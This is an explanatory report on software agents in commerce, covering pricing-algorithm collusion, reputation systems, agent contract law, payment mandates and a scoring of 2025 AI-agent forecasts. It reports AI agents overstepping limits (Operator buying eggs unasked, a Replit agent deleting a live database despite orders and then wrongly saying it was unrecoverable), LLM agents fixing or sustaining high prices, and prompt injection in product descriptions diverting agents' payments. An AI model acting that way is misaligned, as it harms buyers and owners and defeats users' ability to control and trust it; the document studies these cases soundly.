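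IBM's researchers also predicted a race to change prices fastest. They worried that sellers would swamp shopping agents with millions of requests, and expected the agents to start charging for price information. Amazon avoided this problem by sending sellers' software near-immediate notices of rivals' price changes. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that the race itself may harm buyers, even without collusion. A slow shop gains little by cutting its price if it knows a faster one will undercut it within minutes, so it keeps its price high. The faster shop then only has to charge slightly less.

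### Learned collusion in the laboratory

Twenty years after IBM's experiments, economists returned to Q-learning with the opposite concern, that pricing programs would learn to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The two products were similar but not identical, so a small price cut attracted only some of the rival's customers. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. They typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn over normal competition.

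High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program may not have learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable. Adding sellers reduced the collusion but did not eliminate it. In the main version of the experiment, the programs gained 85% of the extra profit a cartel would earn with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

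Language models can reach similar results without long trial and error. In a study first posted in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent received the recent prices and profits and could leave notes for itself. Prices settled above the competitive level, and they were higher when the agents were told not to undermine profitability than when they were told that a lower price usually sells more. A shop owner might choose either wording without thinking about collusion.

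Agents that can write to each other can agree on prices explicitly. In early 2026 the company Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulation where several models ran competing vending machines. Claude proposed common prices to its rivals, and they accepted. This is ordinary price-fixing, which would be illegal between real businesses. Fish and her co-authors, by contrast, found high prices without any messages between sellers.

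### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, most of which occurred around the time the software spread. A station might adopt the software because its local market is changing, which would confuse cause and effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to estimate the effect on individual stations.

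In a 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors estimated that margins rose by 9% at stations with local competitors that adopted the software, but did not rise at those without competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. The published study also found that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted it.

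Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, since it should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins in the two-station markets also took about a year to rise, which would fit programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. But the study contains no observations of how the software worked. Harrington (2024) points out that one developer, a2i Systems, had many German customers, so competing stations may sometimes have used the same product. Its design could then have kept prices high without any learning.

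### How far the laboratory results carry over

The most practical objection to Calvano's experiment is that the programs learn too slowly. They needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. In 2015 Amazon's documentation allowed sellers to change a price only once every 20 minutes, and at that rate 850,000 rounds would take about 32 years. Costs and competitors would change many times before the programs settled. A seller could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals that behave differently from the simulated ones.

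The result also depends on how the programs learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices stayed close to the competitive level if the programs also calculated what each price they had not chosen would have earned. Such programs quickly learn that undercutting is profitable. Sellers might still prefer programs that learn more slowly if those make them more money.

Real sellers also control more than price. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated programs that set both prices and advertising bids. When buyers found it hard to search, the programs learned to bid less for advertising, which lowered the sellers' costs and could bring prices below the competitive level. Collusion between programs can thus benefit buyers while reducing the revenue of whoever sells the advertising.

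Musolff and the German study both found higher prices outside the laboratory, which answers part of the sceptics' case, but neither shows that sellers' programs learned to collude on their own. On Amazon, software companies designed the resetting strategies and sellers chose to switch them on. The objection about time is weaker for language models, because GPT-4 needed no training in the market, but researchers have yet to measure how such models affect prices when real shops use them. So far, the evidence that pricing software can raise prices is much stronger than the evidence that it does so by learning to collude on its own.

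### What the law forbids

American antitrust law mainly targets agreements between competitors, including those carried out with software. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a seller of posters on Amazon who had agreed on prices with competitors and then used pricing programs to set them. But if two sellers' programs independently learn that undercutting does not pay, there may be no agreement to prosecute, as Greenwald and Kephart noted in 1999.

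Recent cases mostly concern competitors that use the same software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors collude through the company that supplies their software. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and would require any private data it is trained on to be at least a year old.

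Using the same pricing software does not by itself make competitors liable under antitrust law. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same program. The guests who sued had dropped their argument that the hotels conspired with one another, and the court held that the separate licences did not restrain competition for rooms.

Some states have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 forbids businesses in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's prices. The California law would still be difficult to apply to Calvano's programs, because each seller could run its own software without coercing anyone.

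### IBM's forecast in hindsight

The forecast that sellers would hand pricing to programs was correct. By 2011, when Eisen wrote about the fly book, several companies were selling repricing services, mainly because, as IBM had said, sellers had to react to rivals whose prices buyers could easily compare. On Amazon, however, the Buy Box does much of the comparing for buyers. The larger prediction, that billions of agents would trade information with one another by about 2010, was wrong.

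The forecast that pricing programs could produce price cycles also held. Such cycles appeared, but they were not the norm on Amazon, and sellers started many of them deliberately to escape a price war.

The later worry about high prices is more a criticism of how IBM's researchers interpreted their models than of the models themselves. Their trial-and-error sellers colluded in 1999, and their two learning sellers earned nearly as much as a cartel in 2000. Kephart and colleagues called the second outcome "mutually beneficial", but it benefited the sellers, not the buyers.

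## Trust, fraud and responsibility

Someone who lets an agent spend their money takes a more personal risk than a seller who uses a pricing program. The agent may trade with a cheat, fall for a trick or buy the wrong thing, whereas a seller can watch the program and absorb an occasional mistake. Several people warned of these risks to buyers in the 1990s, and most of them proposed a remedy.

- In May 1994 David Bennahum wrote in The Economist that an agent "looks disconcertingly like a computer virus", since it might do things on other people's computers that they did not want. General Magic's remedy was isolation. Outside the Telescript engine, an agent would be meaningless data, according to the passage in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database.
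- Bennahum also noted that agents which buy things need money or credit and "some kind of power of attorney". General Magic planned to give them "unforgeable digital fingerprints", using technology from the encryption company RSA Data Security. These would vouch for the owner's identity and prove that nobody had corrupted the agent, as another entry in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database records.
- In 1995 Pattie Maes raised the question of who answers for an agent that makes an unwanted purchase or takes up too much time on a machine. The statements that Elon University has collected include no legal answer to it.
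- After the Kasbah trial of October 1996, Chavez and colleagues planned a "Better Business Bureau" where users could report people who backed out of deals. An owner could then forbid an agent to negotiate with anyone below a chosen level of trust.

Mobile agent researchers studied hostile agents and hostile computers as separate problems. To protect computers from hostile agents, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University had the sender attach a mathematical proof that the agent obeyed the computer's safety rules. The computer only had to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

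Protecting an agent from the computers it visited was harder. In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin showed that a computer could run some encrypted calculations without learning what they were, but their method covered only polynomials and ratios of polynomials. Giovanni Vigna proposed that each computer keep a log of what an agent did there, so that an owner who suspected cheating could replay the run and check. These problems became less urgent once agents stopped moving between computers, but dishonest traders became a bigger problem as eBay grew.

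### Sporas

A reputation system turns reports of a trader's past dealings into a public score. On eBay, a good report added a point and a bad one removed a point. In *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, Zacharia and Maes (2000) objected that a seller could cheat 20% of the time and still have a rising score. After 100 rated sales, 20 of them dishonest, the score would be +60.

Giorgos Zacharia, Alexandros Moukas and Maes had presented an alternative called Sporas in 1999. Everyone starts at 0 and can rise to D = 3,000. After a deal, the other party gives a rating W between 0.1 (terrible) and 1 (perfect), and the trader's score R changes as follows:

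new R = R + (1/θ) × Φ(R) × R_other × (W − R/D)

The bracket compares the rating with the one that the current score predicts. R_other is the score of the person giving the rating, so a respected trader's opinion counts for more. The number θ sets the system's memory, and a small θ gives recent ratings more influence. Φ(R) slows down changes for traders near the top:

Φ(R) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(R − D)/σ))

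With σ = 330, Φ stays above 0.9 up to a score of 2,250 and falls to 0.5 at 3,000.

Suppose θ is 10 and a seller with a score of 1,500 gets a rating of 0.9 from a buyer with a score of 2,400. The expected rating is the seller's score divided by 3,000, or 0.5, so this one is 0.4 higher. With Φ at about 0.99, the seller gains 0.1 × 0.99 × 2,400 × 0.4, or about 95 points. The same rating from a buyer with a score of 300 would add only about 12. This makes it less useful to create fake users who praise each other, and Sporas also keeps only the latest rating between any two users.

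Zacharia and Maes simulated a trader who behaves well for the first third of the time, earning ratings around 0.8, and then turns dishonest and earns about 0.3. A plain average of the ratings would still be about 0.47 at the end. Their reputation system, Sporas, adjusted to the change in fewer than 20 ratings.

However, a rater with a score of 0 has no influence under this rule, so no score would ever rise in a market where everybody is new. In another of the simulations, the 100 users started at 300, which avoids the problem. Their scores took about 16 ratings each to settle reasonably close to their true levels. Even then, one poor trader with a true level of 327 had a score of 692.

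A companion system, Histos, gave each user a personalized score for a trader. Suppose Ann has rated Bob 0.9 and Carl 0.6, Bob has rated a seller 0.5, and Carl has rated the same seller 1.0. Histos weights the two seller ratings by Ann's ratings of Bob and Carl, which gives (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0)/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.7, or a score of 2,100. If no short chain of ratings links Ann to the seller, she sees the seller's Sporas score.

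### Why newcomers have to pay

A bad score doesn't deter users who can register again under another name. Sporas therefore starts everyone at the minimum score, which Zacharia and Maes admitted treats all new users very unfavourably. Friedman and Resnick (1999) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that such a disadvantage to newcomers is hard to avoid.

In their model, players meet at random in each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0 each. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who have just cheated without cause, and players then gain nothing overall by cheating. But if new names are free and everybody trusts newcomers, a player can cheat in every round under a new name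 and get 2 each time instead of 1.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting that established players will cheat them at first. A player who cheats an established partner gains 1 extra point now but has to return under a new name in the next round, when they will probably lose 1 point instead of gaining 1, a difference of 2. Cheating therefore leaves players worse off on average if they have more than an even chance of still being in the market for that next round. But honest newcomers are cheated too, and a meeting between a newcomer and an established player produces 1 point in total instead of 2.

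Players could also agree to trust everyone until someone cheats, and never cooperate after that. This works in theory, but a single malicious person or accidental keystroke would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than making newcomers pay dues.

They considered two ways around the problem. One is an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive but also keeps out people who would gain little from the market. The other is a certificate that gives each person a single, permanent pseudonym for each market. The issuer guarantees that nobody gets two in the same market, and encryption keeps the pseudonym separate from the person's real name.

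Their argument applies even more strongly to software agents, because one person can create thousands of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the measures that are still missing and that other safeguards depend on.

### What eBay's feedback was worth

By 2006, at least 15 studies had looked at whether a good reputation on eBay pays. Most found some benefit, but three found no effect from positive feedback. Comparing different sellers can mislead because those with more positive feedback may also write better descriptions. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards (*The value of reputation on eBay*, 2006). The dealer prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random,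 under his usual name and the other under a new one.

Buyers were willing to pay more for the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price. This is roughly what Friedman and Resnick meant by dues. In a smaller experiment, one or two negative reports did not affect what buyers would pay a new seller, which fits the theory less well.

The scores became less informative over time. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and that a seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth. Of more than 44 million American transactions in October 2011, only 0.39% had negative feedback, yet buyers opened a formal dispute over more than 1%. Evidently, many unhappy buyers did not leave negative feedback. Some may have feared harassment, and until 2008 sellers could also retaliate with negative feedback.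 Saeedi and co-authors found that marketplace quality improved after eBay stopped sellers from doing this.

Nosko and Tadelis treated a lack of feedback from buyers as a bad sign. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive reports and one negative, but one made 120 sales and the other 150. Both have a score of 99%, but the first received positive reports on 82.5% of sales and the second on only 66%. When eBay gave sellers with a higher share of positive reports per sale more prominence in some buyers' search results, those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again.

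Scores also rose over time. On a large site for hiring freelancers, the share of workers with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) compared the stars with the wording of the written reviews and estimated that more than half of the rise in scores came from employers lowering their standards. The site also asked employers for a private opinion, and 28.4% of those who said they would definitely not hire the worker again had given at least four stars in public. The private scores started rising too when the site began to publish their averages. In a later version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) reported that ratings had become more positive in five online marketplaces.

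Other scores were fraudulent. According to *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sellers on Amazon bought reviews through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. These reviews raised their products' ratings only briefly but had a large effect on sales. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the buying and selling of fake reviews.

The idea behind Kasbah's bureau held up, since public ratings helped millions of strangers trade. Sporas would not have prevented the rating inflation, because it depends on raters reporting what they think. If every buyer gives a perfect 1, every active seller's score drifts towards 3,000, however good or bad the seller is.

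### Contracts made by programs

In 1999, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gave a partial legal answer to Maes's question about responsibility. Every American state except New York has since adopted this model law. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person was aware of their actions.

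The drafters regarded the program as its user's tool, so the user is generally responsible for the result. In their official comments, they added that advances in AI might produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

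The law is less clear when an agent makes a mistake. Under the Act, a person who accidentally orders 100 books instead of 10 from a shop's program can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the person reports it promptly. If the buyer's agent makes the same error, the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake, where the outcome may depend on what the seller knew.

Courts find that difficult even with simple programs. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal heard a case in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court refused to undo the contracts, and the majority looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its decisions in advance.

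It is also unsettled who bears the loss when a stranger tricks an agent into paying. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but a bank might argue that customers who give an agent their card have authorized whatever it buys.

### When an agent obeys a stranger

A language-model agent is easy to trick with prompt injection, because the model receives its owner's request and the web pages it reads as a single stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. An attacker may only need to plant instructions in a product description, a review or an email, without breaking into any computer.

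Developers train models to ignore such text, scan for it, and restrict what an agent may do after it reads material from strangers. These defences help, but none is complete. In December 2025 OpenAI compared the problem to scams aimed at people and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

ShopBot, a shopping agent of the 1990s, did not have this weakness because it extracted only product names and prices from a shop's page. A dishonest shop could show it a false price, but no wording on the page could make it send its owner's card number to someone else.

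In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested several kinds of deception in a simulated market. Buyers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors by talking to the agents of competing businesses. Some businesses put a trick in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented customer reviews, false warnings about rivals or a prompt injection. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

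Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the tricks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but a prompt injection written as an emergency warning raised the dishonest restaurant's average to 1.6 payments. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment. Fake awards and claims of popularity also worked on the small models, much as paid reviews work on human customers.

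Agents also made poor choices when businesses were honest. Depending on the model and the market, they took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, as it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Businesses in such a market would have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

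Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, so those percentages do not show how much customers lost. Another experiment gives a better idea because it measured each customer's benefit, defined as the value of an order that met every requirement, minus the price. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

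ShopBot, a program from 1997, queried every shop on its list and sorted the offers by price, so the best-known models of 2025 were worse than ShopBot on this point. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may well do better.

### Eggs and a deleted database

Some agents have exceeded their instructions without anyone tricking them. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and other charges, although he had not asked it to buy anything. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. Maes had described an almost identical unwanted purchase thirty years earlier.

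In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep the agent's test work separate from live databases.

In both cases the restriction depended on the model following it. A limit enforced by separate software, like Telescript's permits, would have worked regardless of what the model did. Payment companies are now building such limits for purchases.

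### Proving what the user agreed to

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its main element is the mandate, a record of what the user has agreed to, with a digital signature. In the original design, a purchase made while the user is away works roughly like this:

1. The user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for at most $200 in total.
2. The agent turns the request into an "intent mandate" that lists the conditions. The user checks it and signs it with a secret key stored on a phone or computer.
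3. When the tickets go on sale, the shop puts together an offer with the exact seats and price, and signs it.
4. If the offer meets the conditions, the agent accepts it. The payment company receives evidence of the user's consent and a notice that an agent made the purchase.

A signature is valid only for the exact record the user signed, so changing $200 to $2,000 would make verification fail. The procedure is simpler if the user is present, because they can sign the final offer with its exact price.

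If the customer later denies ordering the tickets, the mandate is good evidence of what the customer allowed, but it does not show that the agent chose well. An attacker who takes control of the agent could still make it spend $200 on bad seats, but not $2,000. The customer also has to read the mandate before signing it, and people often agree to terms they have not read.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop, so the shop can distinguish it from an unknown program. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a code for a particular agent. OpenAI's Wallet, according to Wahba, connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard. Some competitors have also cooperated, with Mastercard and PayPal among the more than 60 organizations that worked with Google on AP2.

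It is too early to tell whether such schemes will persuade people to let agents pay. Wahba reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, less than half the share who have used AI for some shopping task. The share who would let an agent pay is probably even lower, because survey respondents risk no money by saying they trust one.

### How the warnings and remedies turned out

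Bennahum's remedy was signatures that would let an agent prove whom it acts for and that it had not been corrupted. The first part came *late*. General Magic promised such signatures for Telescript in 1994, and the large payment companies began to offer them to shopping agents in 2025. The second part was *wrong* for language-model agents. A signature can show that nobody has altered a program, but prompt injection can corrupt an agent without altering the program or the model, because it changes only the text that the model reads.

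The warnings were better than the remedies. Maes's forecast that people would argue about who is responsible for an agent's actions *held*. Bennahum's comparison of agents with viruses came true by *another route*. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity is about an agent that does unwanted things on Amazon's computers, but the agent reaches them through a customer's account instead of moving onto them as a program.

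The forecasters therefore predicted the main kinds of trouble but missed what became the most distinctive attack on agents. The underlying weakness was already known. In 1995 viruses spread through Word documents that contained commands, and in 1998 the hacker magazine Phrack explained how text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Nobody quoted here applied this to agents, which is understandable because the agents of the time did not take instructions from the pages they read.

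Programmers can prevent the database attack by keeping commands and data strictly separate. This is much harder for a language-model agent because users want it to act on what it reads, such as directions in an email from a colleague.

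## Recent forecasts about AI agents, scored the same way

By January 2025, the outcomes of most 1990s predictions about agents were known. Travelling agents had failed, websites had replaced most shopping agents, and Maes's assistants had arrived decades late and in a way she did not foresee. This record seemed to show that agents always take much longer than their promoters expect. Forecasts made during 2025 are a good test of that rule because several had deadlines that have now passed.

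### Six forecasts from 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Another OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, gave booking hotels and filling out paperwork as examples, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* A public scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists Altman's forecast as "Missed", but the results were mixed. By the end of 2025 agents could carry out long programming tasks, and many programmers used them. Few people used agents for the errands Weil mentioned, and there is little sign that agents materially changed what companies in general produced that year.

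In March, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as missed too. In October, Amodei said it was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The result depends on whose code is counted, but the date was too early for the software industry as a whole.

In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. For mid-2025, they predicted assistants that could order a burrito but would "struggle to get widespread usage", and coding agents that would begin to transform programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged both predictions accurate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Of the six forecasts, this one was the most accurate on adoption, because it distinguished programmers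 from everyone else. The forecast overestimated how quickly capability would improve. The best mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5%, compared with the predicted 85%.

In June, the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The deadline is still a year away, and even then the projects will be difficult to count. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling such products offered real agents, which recalls the "compression agents" Nwana complained about. The use of agents could also grow rapidly despite a high cancellation rate. If companies start 100 projects and cancel 45, Gartner will have been right, and the companies will still have 55 more agents at work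 than before.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) reports his view that agents "don't have enough intelligence". He also thought they were poor at operating computers and unable to keep learning on the job. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent, something like an employee or an intern. Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day earlier. Because their definitions differed, they did not necessarily disagree about what the programs could do.

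The sixth forecast came from the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich. It predicted that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases completed by agents, and that advertising spending aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this as a miss because it found no evidence that either threshold had been reached. The sales result depended on counting only completed purchases. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI influenced about 20% of online holiday sales in 2025, four times the threshold, but that estimate includes purchases by people who only asked AI for advice. Completed purchases were much rarer. According to Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce*, use of ChatGPT's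 Instant Checkout stayed low from its launch until OpenAI discontinued it.

| Forecast | Capability | Adoption | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | *Held* for programming | *Held* for programming, *wrong* for errands | Not in 2025 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | No separate claim | *Held* at Anthropic by his account, missed elsewhere | No separate claim |
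| *AI 2027*, the part about 2025 | *Late* | *Held* | Open, since most are due in 2027 |
| Gartner: over 40% of projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | No separate claim | Open | No separate claim |
| Karpathy: agents like employees take about a decade | Open until about 2035 | No separate claim | No separate claim |
| State of AI Report: agents complete 5% of a retailer's online sales | *Held*, since agents can complete a purchase | *Wrong* | *Wrong* on advertising |

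### The sceptics' account of 2025 and what 2026 added

At the end of 2025, Newport concluded that the promised year of the agent had not happened. He found coding agents impressive but saw no equivalent for other kinds of work. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes unsuccessfully trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told him that developers were building "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that the technology would never deliver what they had promised. Newport also concluded that nobody knew how to build the digital employees that were supposed to start arriving that year.

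This was a fair description of office work and errands. But Newport treats Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as achievements from earlier years that made the industry optimistic. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May, both after Altman's forecast. They are evidence in Altman's favour, and leaving them out understates what agents achieved in 2025.

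Some of the obstacles that sceptics described were also shrinking at the time. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Karpathy made his ten-year forecast in October 2025. In January 2026, he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December.

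More claims about what AI could not do proved wrong during 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions about what AI would not do that year. One was that AI would not play a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or much help. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June a newer Claude model finished a similar game in about 50 hours.

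By October, agents were doing valuable work in software and science, according to *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The sceptics still had a strong case on financial returns. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) describes a November assessment from Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, which found that AI "is not yet paying its way". Marcus's "never" now looks wrong for programming, but Newport's doubts about a wider effect on companies have held up for another year.

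### Todd's count of the underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Newport. He compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events). Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

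| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
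| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task length in the third row is the time a person would need. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track. His forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. The biggest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

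Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and Todd attributes his own errors partly to often placing his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, in case the acceleration was temporary.

The evidence for Todd's headline is strong on test scores but weaker on agents' effects. All five measures rose because the same models got better, so they count as fewer than five independent surprises. The one measure of everyday use, the share of work tasks, was only modestly above the forecast. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and Todd agrees.

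The claim about "almost everyone" also depends on who is asked. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of them readers of a newsletter and social media posts about AI forecasting. Half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%). Yet even this group underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion). They overestimated public concern about AI about threefold.

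Opinions also swung within those 18 months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called human-level AI before 2029 substantially less likely than it had seemed, because progress in 2025 was not much faster than before. Anyone scoring the optimists that autumn would have judged them more harshly than Todd did a year later.

### Software came first

Programmers were the first large group to hand whole tasks to language-model agents. By September 2025, Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts its annual revenue at over $2.5 billion by the following spring.

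Revenue shows that people will pay for coding agents, but not how much more software the agents help them produce. Writing code is also only one step in making a product. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it, and faster coding may just create a longer queue for those steps.

Programmers' impressions are an unreliable measure of how much AI tools speed up their work. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The agents of late 2026 are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between impression and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys.

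The largest claimed effect is on AI research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that basis, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. The estimate is not conclusive, because it covers one company and has a wide range, but it concerns a kind of effect that agents have not yet had on most other businesses.

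Programming suits agents because they can run a program's tests and learn within minutes whether a change works, while a traveller may discover a mistaken hotel booking only on arrival. Programmers can also restore earlier versions of their files, and they understand the work well enough to check it. Unlike Amazon's customers, they don't need another company's permission to give an agent access.

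### Did anyone in the 1990s expect this?

Hardly any of the well-known agent forecasts of the 1990s named programming as the main use for agents. Programmers were expected to build agents that would handle mail, meetings, travel and shopping. MIT's Programmer's Apprentice project had been working on an assistant for programmers since the 1970s, but it never became a widely used product. Byte came closer than most to predicting coding agents when it suggested that Telescript would help non-programmers create applications.

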